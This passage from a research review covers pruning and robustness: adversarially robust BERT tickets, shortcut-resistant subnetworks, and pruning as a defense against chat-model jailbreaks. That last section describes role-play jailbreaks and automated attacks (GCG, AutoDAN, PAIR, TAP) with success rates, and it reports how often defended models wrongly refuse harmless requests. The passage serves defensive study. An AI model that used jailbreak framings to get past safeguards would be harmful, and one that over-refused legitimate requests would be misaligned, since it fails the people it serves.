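Zheng and colleagues ran their main tests on IMDB (movie reviews), AG News (news articles sorted by topic) and SST-2 (short positive or negative passages). They averaged each result over five runs. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training on word vectors, and InfoBERT adds a penalty based on information theory.

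| Network | IMDB, 20% sparsity | AG News, 40% sparsity | SST-2, 30% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.1 / 12.2 | 94.7 / 14.9 | 92.0 / 5.0 |
| Dense, FreeLB | 94.8 / 27.2 | 95.2 / 24.3 | 91.6 / 14.4 |
| Dense, InfoBERT | 95.2 / 32.4 | 94.4 / 25.1 | 92.1 / 18.3 |
| Ordinary ticket | 94.0 / 7.2 | 93.7 / 11.0 | 92.1 / 4.1 |
| Random mask | 93.1 / 7.4 | 94.0 / 6.3 | 83.2 / 2.4 |
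| Robust ticket | 93.8 / 55.6 | 94.9 / 28.5 | 90.9 / 26.7 |

The ordinary tickets matched the dense network on clean text from IMDB and SST-2 but were easier to fool on all three datasets. The robust tickets were much harder to fool than the ordinarily fine-tuned dense network, and they beat both defended dense networks under TextFooler. Under BERT-Attack, the robust ticket's accuracy on IMDB was 55.2%, compared with 7.8% for the ordinarily fine-tuned dense network. The gains were smaller under TextBugger, and on SST-2 the FreeLB network was slightly ahead (42.4% against 42.1%).

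The robust ticket also did better on three tasks that compare two pieces of text. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 24.8% to 47.2% with no loss of clean accuracy.

The choice of sparsity favored the robust tickets, because Zheng and colleagues tried sparsities between 10% and 90%, reported the most robust result, and compared it with an ordinary ticket of the same sparsity. Robustness rose with sparsity up to a point and then fell faster than clean accuracy. At very high sparsity, the robust tickets were no better than ordinary ones.

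#### What does each ingredient add?

The next table gives accuracy under TextFooler after changing one part of the method at a time.

| Version | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ticket | 55.6% | 28.5% | 26.7% |
| Magnitude pruning instead of a learned mask | 15.1% | 16.1% | 6.2% |
| Learned mask, no attacks in the search | 5.4% | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| Robust mask, new random weights | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
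| Dense network, weights outside the ticket randomized | 13.4% | 21.8% | 15.7% |
| The same dense network, trained for 10 epochs instead of 3 | 18.6% | 24.6% | 27.5% |

The BERT tickets needed both the learned mask and the attacks to be robust. In adversarially trained image classifiers, by contrast, masks from ordinary training worked about as well as masks from adversarial training. This difference makes sense because only the image tickets had a final round of adversarial training in which they could learn robustness.

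Random starting weights ruined the tickets, but this is weak evidence for a special set of initial weights, because erasing everything BERT learned in pretraining would harm any subnetwork. The random mask in the earlier table is a better control because it kept the pretrained weights and had the same sparsity in each layer as the robust ticket. It scored 48 points lower than that ticket on IMDB. The choice of individual connections therefore mattered far more here than in Kim's image classifiers.

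The last two rows come from a test of whether the network needs to be sparse. Zheng and colleagues kept all of BERT's connections but gave the weights outside the ticket new random values. This network was more robust than ordinary BERT on all three datasets, so some pretrained weights seem to make the fine-tuned model easier to fool. With longer training, the dense network did slightly better than the ticket on SST-2, both under attack and on clean text (91.9% against 90.9%). Replacing the harmful weights may sometimes work as well as removing them, although on IMDB the ticket stayed 37 points ahead.

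### Finding a robust ticket early

Learning a mask for 20 epochs under attack is slow. Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* that a coarser mask typically settles after only 0.15 to 0.3 epochs of adversarial training. Their mask removes whole attention heads, which relate words to one another, and whole neurons from the layers between them. BERT has 12 heads and 3,072 such neurons in each of its 12 layers.

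The search multiplies the output of every head and neuron by a coefficient c. It trains the coefficients together with the weights θ on:

adversarial loss(θ, c) + λ_H · Σ|c_H| + λ_F · Σ|c_F|

The subscripts H and F stand for heads and neurons. The two penalties push the coefficients of unneeded parts toward zero. To decide when to stop, the search does the following:

1. Every 0.05 epochs, mark the heads and neurons with the smallest coefficients for removal.
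2. Compare this mask with the previous one and compute the share of entries that differ.
3. Stop once that share has stayed below 0.1 for both heads and neurons five times in a row.

Xi and colleagues then removed a sixth of the heads and 20% to 40% of the neurons, returned the rest to their pretrained weights, and fine-tuned the ticket normally for 10 epochs. Robust Bird, the early-mask method for image classifiers, does the opposite and uses attacks only after the search.

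The table shows clean accuracy, accuracy under TextFooler, and training speed relative to PGD. The times for both kinds of ticket include the ticket search.

| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1 / 11.8 | 92.2 / 17.9 | 94.6 / 28.6 | 6.8–10.1× |
| PGD | 93.2 / 30.2 | 93.2 / 18.1 | 95.0 / 36.8 | 1× |
| FreeLB | 93.2 / 35.0 | 91.7 / 29.4 | 95.0 / 34.8 | 1.2–1.4× |
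| Zheng and colleagues' tickets | 91.8 / 58.6 | 90.9 / 28.6 | 94.9 / 35.2 | 0.4× |
| Early-bird tickets | 91.8 / 63.8 | 92.8 / 28.8 | 94.4 / 41.0 | 7.0–13.7× |

The early-bird tickets trained 7 to 14 times as fast as PGD, mostly because they skip the attacks after the search. Ordinary fine-tuning, which also skips the attacks, is 7 to 10 times as fast as PGD. The tickets took about a quarter less time than ordinary fine-tuning on IMDB and SST-2, and 3% less on AG News. More usefully, they gained robustness without taking longer to train than ordinary fine-tuning. Removing whole heads and neurons also makes the model run faster on ordinary hardware.

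#### How large are the gains?

The two studies report different levels of robustness for ordinary BERT. On SST-2, its accuracy under TextFooler was 5.0% in Zheng and colleagues' study and 17.9% in Xi and colleagues'. On AG News, it was 14.9% and 28.6%. Longer training may explain part of the difference, since Xi and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 epochs while Zheng and colleagues used BERT's default settings. With the stronger baseline, the advantage of Zheng and colleagues' tickets over ordinary fine-tuning falls from 21.7 points to 10.7 on SST-2 and from 13.6 to 6.6 on AG News, but remains above 40 points on IMDB.

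The early-bird tickets' lead on AG News is also uncertain. Xi and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen texts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. The tickets led PGD by 4.2 points under TextFooler and trailed it by 6.4 under TextBugger.

The large IMDB gains are surprising because the networks' final training included no attacks. Xi and colleagues found that removing an equal share of heads and neurons from every layer gave 1.2% accuracy under attack, while letting the shares vary between layers gave 63.8%. Clean accuracy was almost the same (91.5% and 91.7%). One possible explanation is that the mask removes the connections that an attacker exploits. Another is that the tickets mislead TextFooler's search without being harder to fool. TextFooler ranks words by how much they affect the model's confidence, so the search could fail on a ticket whose confidence barely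 changes. Attacking the tickets with texts made to fool a different model would help to separate these explanations, as it did for the double-win image tickets.

#### Are they winning tickets?

Both kinds of robust ticket start from pretrained weights and train without the rest of the network, so they can qualify as winning tickets under the looser definition, which allows early weights in place of random ones. The early-bird tickets came within half a point of ordinary fine-tuning on clean text in all five tasks tested. Zheng and colleagues' tickets came within half a point on IMDB and AG News but were 1.1 points behind on SST-2.

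They are not very sparse, however. The early-bird tickets left out between 19% and 32% of the weights, not counting the word vectors. Random masks with the same sparsity trailed the dense network by only 0.6 to 1.3 points on clean text. At these sparsities, the tickets differ from random masks mainly in their accuracy under attack.

### When word overlap is misleading

A model can also fail on text that nobody has altered. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. Pairs that share many words usually have the answer "yes", so a model can do well by counting shared words. That shortcut fails on "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", because the two sentences share every word but the first doesn't imply the second.

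Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, tested BERT subnetworks on three tasks, each with extra test sets on which the usual shortcut fails:

- **Inference.** They trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, where shared words no longer predict the answer.
- **Paraphrase.** They trained on pairs of questions from QQP and tested on PAWS, where pairs with nearly the same words often differ in meaning.
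- **Fact checking.** They trained on FEVER, where the wording of a claim often gives away whether it is true, and tested on FEVER-Symmetric, which removes that clue.

Unlike Desai and colleagues' product-review tickets, most of these subnetworks had no training on the new data, which is a harder test.

#### Three orders of pruning and fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues made subnetworks in three ways:

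- **Fine-tune, then prune.** They fine-tuned BERT and looked for a subnetwork inside it. One version left the fine-tuned weights unchanged, while the other used magnitude pruning and continued training.
- **Prune, then fine-tune.** They found a mask, returned the surviving weights to their pretrained values, and fine-tuned the subnetwork alone. This is the only order that can produce a winning ticket.
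- **Prune only.** They looked for a subnetwork in pretrained BERT that could do the task without any change to its weights. This resembles a strong ticket, except that the weights are pretrained instead of random.

They used either the ordinary loss or one that discourages the shortcut, called product of experts. For the second, they first trained a simple classifier on the shortcut alone, for example on how many words two sentences share. They then multiplied its probability for each answer by the main model's and rescaled the products to add up to one. The loss is:

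L = −log( p(y) · b(y) / Σ p(k) · b(k) )

Here p comes from the main model, b comes from the shortcut classifier, y is the correct answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers k. Suppose there are two answers and the main model gives each a probability of 50%. If the shortcut classifier gives the correct answer 90%, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives the correct answer 10%, the loss is about 2.3. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the shortcut classifier gets wrong.

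#### Results without the new data

Subnetworks pruned from an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT kept at least 95% of its performance on the original tasks at up to 70% sparsity. That standard is loose, since BERT had 84.4% accuracy on MNLI in Zheng and colleagues' tests, and a subnetwork would need only 80.2% to meet it.

Pruning with the ordinary loss slightly improved results on HANS and PAWS. The shortcut-discouraging loss gave larger improvements, even when the remaining weights were unchanged. An ordinary BERT that relies on shortcuts therefore contains subnetworks that rely on them less, much like those BISE found in image classifiers.

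When the dense BERT was also fine-tuned with product of experts, its subnetworks matched it at up to 70% sparsity but did not beat it. The results for BERT-large show the size of the effects. Its subnetworks come from the ordinarily fine-tuned model, with a mask learned using product of experts.

| Network | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary loss | 86.8% | 69.4% |
| Dense, product of experts | 86.3% | 76.3% |
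| 50% sparsity | 85.5% | 75.4% |
| 70% sparsity | 77.5% | 60.2% |
| 70% sparsity, reached gradually from 50% | 84.8% | 70.2% |

At 50% sparsity, the subnetwork scored 6 points higher on HANS than the ordinary dense model, but on both datasets it scored slightly below the dense model trained with the better loss. Most of the gain thus comes from using knowledge of the shortcut in training. Pruning's benefit is that it removes half the weights while preserving most of that gain.

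Subnetworks trained alone gave similar results. They relied less on shortcuts than dense BERT did when their masks were learned using product of experts and they were then fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Fine-tuning them with product of experts as well helped more, and made them about equal to a dense BERT trained with that method. Some match the dense network on the original task closely enough to count as winning tickets in the looser sense, but meeting the 95% standard isn't enough to establish that a subnetwork is one. In the prune-only order, subnetworks remained competitive below about 50% sparsity.

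Some apparent gains at high sparsity were not real. On one version of PAWS, 71.8% of the pairs are not paraphrases, but ordinary BERT calls most of them paraphrases. A subnetwork pruned too heavily to do the original task can score better there by guessing. Liu and colleagues therefore discounted improvements that came with a large drop in performance on the original task.

These searches used no HANS, PAWS or FEVER-Symmetric examples, but they still relied on outside knowledge, because someone had to identify each shortcut and build a classifier for it. Liu and colleagues also noticed that accuracy on the new data kept improving late in some searches, so they ignored masks from the first 70% of training when they pruned a fine-tuned BERT.

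#### Results with the new data

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues added examples from the new distributions to the search, to see how good a subnetwork could be. With HANS training examples, subnetworks of fine-tuned BERT at 20% to 70% sparsity scored nearly 100% on the HANS test and stayed close to dense BERT on MNLI. When they reset one of these subnetworks, at 50% sparsity, to its pretrained weights and fine-tuned it on MNLI alone, it still scored nearly 90% on HANS.

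The first result is less surprising, because the search had already used HANS examples. The second is more informative, because only the mask carried over from those examples. A dense BERT trained on the same mixture might also have scored close to 100%, and without that comparison the experiment doesn't show that sparsity helped.

The improvement was smaller on the other tasks. For fact checking, Liu and colleagues had only 708 examples from the new distribution for the search, which they copied ten times. Performance on one of the two test sets stayed well below performance on the original task.

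### Chat models and jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get the refused content, for example by framing the request as role-play. A jailbreak doesn't need to resemble an ordinary prompt, so there is no equivalent of ε. A model that refuses everything would resist every jailbreak but be useless, so a good defense must also avoid refusing harmless requests.

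#### Removing "unsafe tickets"

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, suggest that chat models keep subnetworks from pretraining that produce harmful answers. Their method looks for weights that are more active in a model's unsafe answers than in its safe ones, and removes them in small steps until about 3% of the weights are gone. The quickest version took under eight minutes on Mistral-7B, a chat model with about 7 billion weights.

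The table compares a slower, more thorough version on Mistral-7B with a defense that only adds a long safety instruction to each prompt. GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP are automated ways to write jailbreaks. Another language model scored usefulness out of 10.

| Measure | Original | Pruned | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to plain harmful requests | 22.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| GCG success | 53.2% | 17.5% | 0% |
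| AutoDAN success | 45.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| PAIR success | 54.0% | 21.8% | 8.3% |
| TAP success | 51.2% | 13.5% | 4.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 22.7% | 46.0% | 59.7% |
| Usefulness | 8.07 | 7.13 | 7.33 |

Pruning cut the success of every attack by more than half, but it doubled the share of harmless requests that the model refused. These requests are deliberately similar to harmful ones, so the share would be lower in everyday use. Si and colleagues describe the loss of general performance as negligible, though usefulness fell by 12%. The safety instruction blocked three of the four attacks more often than pruning did and preserved slightly more usefulness. But it refused even more harmless requests and added 775 tokens (word pieces) to every prompt, which more than doubled the processing time.

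Both the choice of weights and their gradual removal were important. Removing 3% of the weights evenly across the model in one pass left 11.2% of answers unsafe and reduced usefulness to 2.70.

The method also reduced unsafe answers in two larger Mistral models, with 12 and 23 billion weights, and in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, but usefulness fell in all of them. In a Llama-3 model whose earlier fine-tuning had damaged its safety training, the PAIR attack still succeeded 43% of the time after pruning, down from 68.2%.

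Two features of the tests could make the method look better than it is. The same classifier, Llama Guard, labeled the answers that guided the pruning and scored the final results, and by its developer's measurements it misses about three in ten unsafe answers. Si and colleagues name only the original Mistral-7B as the target of the four attacks. If they reused the prompts from those attacks on the pruned model, they measured how well the attacks transfer, and attacks aimed directly at the pruned model would probably succeed more often.

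Despite the name, neither the removed weights nor the remaining ones form a winning ticket. Si and colleagues never reset the remaining weights to earlier values or retrained them. At 3% sparsity, the result is better described as a slightly edited finished model.

#### Pruning that ignores safety

Most people prune a chat model to make it smaller, not safer. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) is the favorable case. It used Wanda, a general-purpose method that scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its input, to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention-layer weights in three 7-billion-weight models, with no retraining. It then put 225 harmful requests into each of ten jailbreak templates.

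At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-2 Chat refused about 8.5% more of these prompts than the original model, but at 30% it refused fewer than the original. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral-7B hardly changed. Hasan and colleagues infer that pruning helps models that already have good safety training, which is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. They removed up to 30% of Mistral's attention weights, chosen by general importance. Si and colleagues made the same version of Mistral much safer by removing 3% of all its weights, chosen for their link to unsafe answers.

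LLaMA-2 Chat kept most of its other abilities at 20% sparsity. Its score fell from 48.3% to 47.5% on a broad knowledge test and from 19.7% to 18.2% on school mathematics.

The evidence for resistance to automated attacks is much weaker. Hasan and colleagues ran GCG on only ten harmful requests. The attack succeeded on four with the original LLaMA-2 Chat, five at 10% sparsity, four at 20%, none at 30% and four at 40%. They call the result at 30% statistically significant, but a two-sided exact test gives about a 9% probability of a difference that large by chance, and this was the best of four comparisons. 30% was also the sparsity at which the model was worse at resisting the jailbreak templates.

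The survey *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) gives a reason to expect harm instead. It argues that refusals depend on a small, specialized set of weights, which a general-purpose method may wrongly treat as unimportant. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) points out that removing selected weights can weaken refusals. Its defense trains a model to spread its refusal behavior over more of the network, and reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90%.

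In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) found that pruning made four chat models less safe even without an attacker. They removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from the models, which had 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, and tested them on plainly unsafe prompts that included no jailbreaks. The models refused 66% to 97% of these prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards.

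However, removing the layers also lowered the models' scores in mathematics and in calling software tools by at least 93%. Their failure to refuse is partly a symptom of this general damage, so it doesn't show that a lightly pruned model with its abilities intact would also fail to refuse.

Dhoka and colleagues then fine-tuned the pruned models briefly, and the mixture of training data strongly affected refusals. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Fine-tuning on equal amounts of six kinds of data, including safety examples, largely restored that pattern. After fine-tuning on a mixture without safety examples, the model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Averaging the rates of correct behavior on the two kinds of prompt hides this difference, giving 73% for the original model and 72% for the one fine-tuned without safety examples.

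## Why does sparsity help robustness in some cases and hurt it in others?

Pruning helps robustness by making a network less sensitive to changes in an image, but hurts it by removing some of the evidence the network uses to choose a class. Whether robustness improves or gets worse depends on which effect is larger. In experiments, a large starting network and many rounds of pruning tend to help, while extreme sparsity and the removal of whole filters tend to hurt. None of the proposed explanations covers all the results.

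### Which differences between experiments matter?

The studies differ in too many ways for their main results to isolate a cause, so comparisons that change mostly one thing are more useful. In the table, the figures on schedules, rounds and width come from Diffenderfer and colleagues, those on sparsity from Kim, and those on corruption type from Hooker and colleagues.

| Factor | Closest comparison | Corruption accuracy |
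|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity, schedule kept low or reset | 70.9% or 72.6% |
| Pruning rounds | The same network, one round or at least four | 72.6% or at least 75% |
| Width | ResNet-18 or a version twice as wide, both at 95% sparsity | 1.9 or 2.5 points above dense |
| Sparsity | ResNet-18 tickets at 50% or 95% | 0.2 points above or 4.2 below dense |
| Corruption type | ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity, noise or other corruptions | 14.2 or 5.1 points below dense |
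| Total training | No controlled comparison | Unknown |

The pruning method can't fully explain why the results differ. Liebenwein and colleagues also used learning-rate rewinding, but they found losses in robustness where Diffenderfer and colleagues found gains. Diffenderfer and colleagues reply that the losses were worse in smaller networks, as their CARD hypothesis predicts.

A network's size relative to its task probably matters. Liebenwein and colleagues' ResNet-18 had about as many weights as the one that gained robustness on CIFAR-10, but it had to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. It may therefore have needed more of its weights, though that wouldn't explain the losses in their VGG16.

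Different scoring methods could explain some of the remaining conflict. A sparse network could gain two points on the average that Diffenderfer and colleagues used and still fail Liebenwein and colleagues' half-point test on Gaussian noise. Scoring the same networks both ways would show how much of the conflict is due to the scoring.

Whether sparsity appears to help can also depend on whether robustness is measured as absolute accuracy on corrupted images or as the drop relative to clean accuracy. At 95% sparsity, corruption lowered the biprop ResNet-18's accuracy by 2.7 points less than it lowered the dense network's. But the biprop network was still 0.3 points less accurate on corrupted images, because it was 3.0 points less accurate on clean ones.

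The effect of sparsity also depends on whether pruning removes individual weights or whole filters. When Liebenwein and colleagues removed individual weights from the very wide WRN16-8, the network could tolerate only 2.3 percentage points less sparsity on corrupted images than on clean ones. The difference was 10.5 points when they removed whole filters.

### A linear example

A linear classifier shows how the same amount of pruning can help or hurt. Suppose it computes a score w·x for an image x and predicts the class y, either +1 or −1, from the score's sign. Its margin is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. An attacker who may move every pixel by ε lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ| at each pixel, so:

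attacked margin = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 100 weights of size 0.1, that sum is 10. If ε is 0.03, the attack lowers a margin of 0.40 by 0.30, to 0.10.

Removing half the weights halves the cost of the attack to 0.15. The result depends on how much of the margin those weights supplied.

| Margin supplied by the removed weights | Clean margin left | Attacked margin | ε needed to reach zero margin |
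|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

When the removed weights supply 0.20 of the margin, pruning halves the attacked margin, but the attacker still needs an ε of 0.04 because pruning halves the classifier's sensitivity as well as its clean margin. This only scales down the score, so doubling the surviving weights in retraining would restore both the clean and attacked margins. Pruning makes this classifier easier to fool only if the removed weights supplied more than half the clean margin.

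Magnitude pruning selects weights only by size, so it treats these cases alike. Learning the mask on attacked images can separate them, because the loss under attack depends on both the evidence and the sensitivity.

Random noise shifts the margin less than an attack does because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.03 at random, the dense classifier's margin typically shifts by 0.03, a tenth of the attack's effect. Removing half the weights reduces the typical shift only to about 0.021, so a smaller loss of margin is enough to cancel the benefit of pruning. If the removed weights supplied between 0.12 and 0.20 of the margin, pruning would make the classifier harder to attack but more vulnerable to noise.

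### What carries over to deep networks?

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, proved a version of this result for whole datasets. For a linear classifier that is equally accurate on two equally common classes, accuracy under the per-pixel attack has an upper limit proportional to:

w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁)

μ₊ and μ₋ are the average correctly classified images of the two classes. Sparsity can raise this limit by lowering ‖w‖₁, but raising an upper limit doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. For attacks that limit the total (Euclidean) size of the change, the formula divides by the weights' Euclidean length instead, and sparsity has no clear advantage. In experiments on handwritten digits, sparse linear classifiers resisted per-pixel attacks better than dense ones but did no better against the other kind.

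Deep networks have no single list of weights connecting pixels to classes. Guo and colleagues therefore use a local Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change near an image. The prediction can't change as long as the attack is smaller than:

(score of the predicted class − score of another class) / L

This must hold for every other class, and only in the neighborhood where L applies. As in the linear case, evidence is divided by sensitivity.

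They also proved that removing weights at random lowers an upper bound on the average L. This is weak support for pruning, because the reduction in the proof comes from the chance that every neuron in the last hidden layer switches off. That chance is usually tiny in a wide network, and when it happens, the network's output doesn't depend on the image. The theorem also doesn't account for how much evidence pruning removes.

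In the experiments, small digit classifiers and larger CIFAR-10 networks became more robust to both per-pixel and Euclidean attacks as sparsity rose, up to a point. Two digit classifiers were pruned beyond that point. One, at 98.2% sparsity, had higher accuracy under FGSM than its dense network (38.2% against 26.6%), but a Euclidean attack could fool it with a change about 20% smaller. The other, at 99.1% sparsity, did worse than its dense network on both measures. All the per-pixel attacks were single-step methods, so the gains might not hold against PGD, a multi-step attack.

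#### Why can extreme sparsity backfire?

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, attribute the loss of robustness to badly conditioned weight matrices. A matrix's condition number κ is the most the matrix can stretch any input divided by the least. If κ is large, a layer may shrink the useful signal in an image while passing the attacker's change at full strength. Heavy pruning can set an entire row or column of the matrix to zero, which makes κ infinite.

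The explanation is plausible, but their theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem is that L/(2‖W‖) ≤ κ(W), where κ(W) is the condition number of the matrix W and ‖W‖ is the most W can stretch an input. For the linear layer in their proof, the left side is at most 1 and κ(W) is at least 1, so the inequality holds for every matrix. Setting a row of W to zero also doesn't make the layer amplify any input more. Their training method, which penalizes high condition numbers, did improve the robustness of heavily pruned networks.

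Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) offer a more complete account in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They study networks in which a few neurons, filters or directions carry most of the total weight. This concentration makes the rest easy to remove, but it also lets an attacker exploit the dominant few.

Their bound for neurons suggests why removing scattered weights and removing whole neurons can have opposite effects. Take a layer of 100 neurons, each with 100 incoming weights of size 0.1. The weights into each neuron add up to 10, which sets how far a per-pixel attack can move it. Now remove 75% of the weights and let retraining restore the layer's original sum of squared weights, so that every surviving weight grows to 0.2:

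- If each neuron keeps 25 scattered weights, they add up to 5, and the neurons become half as sensitive.
- If 25 neurons keep all 100 weights, they add up to 20, and the neurons become twice as sensitive.

Real networks don't have equal weights, and later layers can cancel or strengthen the effect. But the calculation fits the larger robustness losses that Liebenwein and colleagues found with filter pruning.

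Barsbey and colleagues tested the idea by encouraging concentration during training while holding the sum of squared weights fixed. In a small digit classifier, more concentration made compression easier but lowered accuracy under attack. The attacks also lined up more closely with the dominant directions, as the explanation predicts. More concentration also reduced robustness in ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and adversarial training didn't remove the effect.

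Concentration also made networks more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which one fixed change makes the network misclassify many images. Making all the weights larger increased vulnerability to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones, which is good evidence that concentration does something more specific than raise overall sensitivity.

Most of these comparisons used unpruned networks, so the weakness can exist before any weights are removed. They don't show that pruning scattered weights is harmful. When Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from adversarially trained ResNet-18s, no pruned network beat the unpruned baseline.

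### Spare capacity

Liebenwein and colleagues suggest that weights which seem redundant on clean images help the network handle unfamiliar ones. This would explain why pruning affects rare and ambiguous images first, and why larger networks usually tolerate pruning better. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Timpl and colleagues in which sparse networks with fixed masks became more robust when extra width and depth made up for the missing weights.

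But a shortage of weights can't be the whole explanation. When Liebenwein and colleagues added corruptions to the training data, their pruned networks regained much of the robustness they had lost, without any added weights. They conclude that the sparse networks had enough capacity but needed better training. Lost capacity also can't explain why some sparse networks outperform their dense counterparts.

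Wider networks may do better for reasons other than having more weights. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) used sparsity to widen networks without adding weights. Accuracy improved even in linear networks, where extra width doesn't make more complicated functions possible. The tests measured only clean accuracy, but the same design could separate the effects of width and weight count on robustness.

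*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) gives a possible reason. In networks with one hidden layer, estimates of sensitivity near real images fell further below the worst-case estimate as the networks got wider. A wide network may therefore be much less sensitive around real images than its weights suggest. This doesn't show that pruning preserves that lower sensitivity.

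### Regularization and flat minima

Regularization is anything in training that discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Liebenwein and colleagues argue that ordinary training regularizes large networks more strongly than small ones, so pruning loses some of this benefit. Wu and colleagues argue that sparsity is itself a regularizer. Both effects could exist, and which is stronger could depend on the network and how much of it one prunes.

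If regularization explains the gains from sparsity, they should shrink when the dense network gets another strong regularizer. Wu and colleagues found that sparsity's gain on corrupted CIFAR-100 images nearly disappeared with Mixup, and early stopping gives most of the protection against robust overfitting that sparsity does. But in Diffenderfer and colleagues' experiments, a wide network at 95% sparsity was still 1.5 points ahead of its dense version when both were trained with AugMix. Either regularization isn't the whole cause there, or the sparse network's much longer training accounts for the difference.

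Training with wrong labels is a harsher test, because a network that memorizes them does badly on clean test images. *SAFE* flipped a quarter of the CIFAR-10 labels and pruned ResNet-20 with ADMM, a standard constrained-optimization method. Accuracy was 77.0% at 70% sparsity, 76.2% at 80%, 79.4% at 90% and 77.7% at 95%. Adding a search for flat minima raised accuracy to between 89.9% and 91.3%, a far larger gain than extra sparsity gave.

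The flatter networks were also more robust at test time. At 90% sparsity, accuracy on moderately corrupted images rose from 70.1% to 74.0%, and accuracy under a weak PGD attack (ε = 1/255) rose from 49.8% to 56.4%. At 98% sparsity, the gain under attack disappeared. These comparisons show that flatness can help a sparse network, but not that pruning produces flatness. Clean accuracy generally rose too, so part of the gain may come from better training overall.

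*Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2022) found that the low learning rates needed to produce winning tickets from initial weights led to sharper minima. When many labels were wrong, subnetworks trained at higher learning rates did better, even though they weren't winning tickets on clean data.

A winning ticket doesn't have to end up in a sharp minimum. When Sakamoto and Sato used an optimizer that seeks flat minima, a standard measure of sharpness fell from 1,556 to 365 for a ResNet-20 at 90% sparsity, and clean accuracy improved somewhat. They didn't test corrupted inputs or adversarial attacks. Their results suggest that a ticket's flatness depends more on the training method than on sparsity.

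### Sensitivity to noise frequencies

Wu and colleagues' filtering test suggested that their sparse networks rely less on fine detail than dense ones do. The pattern of removed weights may help explain why. In one late layer of ResNet-34, these weights clustered in particular channels, nearly disconnecting some features. The dense network had small weights in similar clusters, so sparse training may strengthen a tendency that ordinary training already has.

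Reduced aliasing is also a plausible mechanism. When a network shrinks its internal images, fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones, which is called aliasing. A network that responds less to fine patterns carries fewer of them into this step, so less is distorted.

Frequency doesn't predict whether pruning will help, since heavy pruning did the most harm on noise, where light sparsity often helped most. Some of Wu and colleagues' largest gains were on brownish and plasma noise, which are normally strongest at low frequencies. Changed frequency sensitivity may be a result of better or worse training and not a separate cause. Repeating the filtering test at several sparsities, with the same training budget for every network, would help determine which it is.

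Diffenderfer and colleagues say they don't know why only certain pruning methods improve robustness. The best-supported account is that sparsity can reduce sensitivity and overfitting, but heavy pruning removes useful evidence, and removing whole filters can concentrate sensitivity in the ones that remain.

### What do existence theorems prove?

Diffenderfer and colleagues also give theoretical support for the CARD hypothesis, using earlier proofs about strong tickets. Start with a dense network of depth ℓ and width w that has bounded weights and is already accurate and robust. Choose an allowed approximation error a and a probability of failure δ. Then a random network with two-valued weights, depth 2ℓ, and width on the order of

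ℓw^(3/2)/a + ℓw · log(ℓw/δ)

contains, with probability at least 1 − δ, a subnetwork whose outputs differ from the dense network's by at most a.

The subnetwork can keep the dense network's robustness because it approximates the dense network over a whole region of inputs. If that region includes the corrupted or attacked images, each class score differs between the two networks by at most a. They then make the same prediction wherever the dense network's top score leads by more than 2a.

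The random network may have to be very large. For a target network with 10 layers of width 100, and with a and δ both at 0.01, the formula gives a width of about one million, ignoring an unknown constant factor. Later proofs reduce the required size. The sparse networks in the CARD experiments came from the same architecture as the dense ones, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem also doesn't show that pruning improves robustness. The subnetwork copies a network that is already robust, including its mistakes, and the same argument would work for a fragile target. The theorem gives only a sufficient size, so it can't be used to identify networks that are too small to prune safely.

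Finally, a proof that a subnetwork exists doesn't provide a practical way to find it. Edge-popup and biprop aren't guaranteed to find the subnetwork in the theorem. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* describes a similar gap for ordinary winning tickets, which researchers still have no practical way to identify before training.
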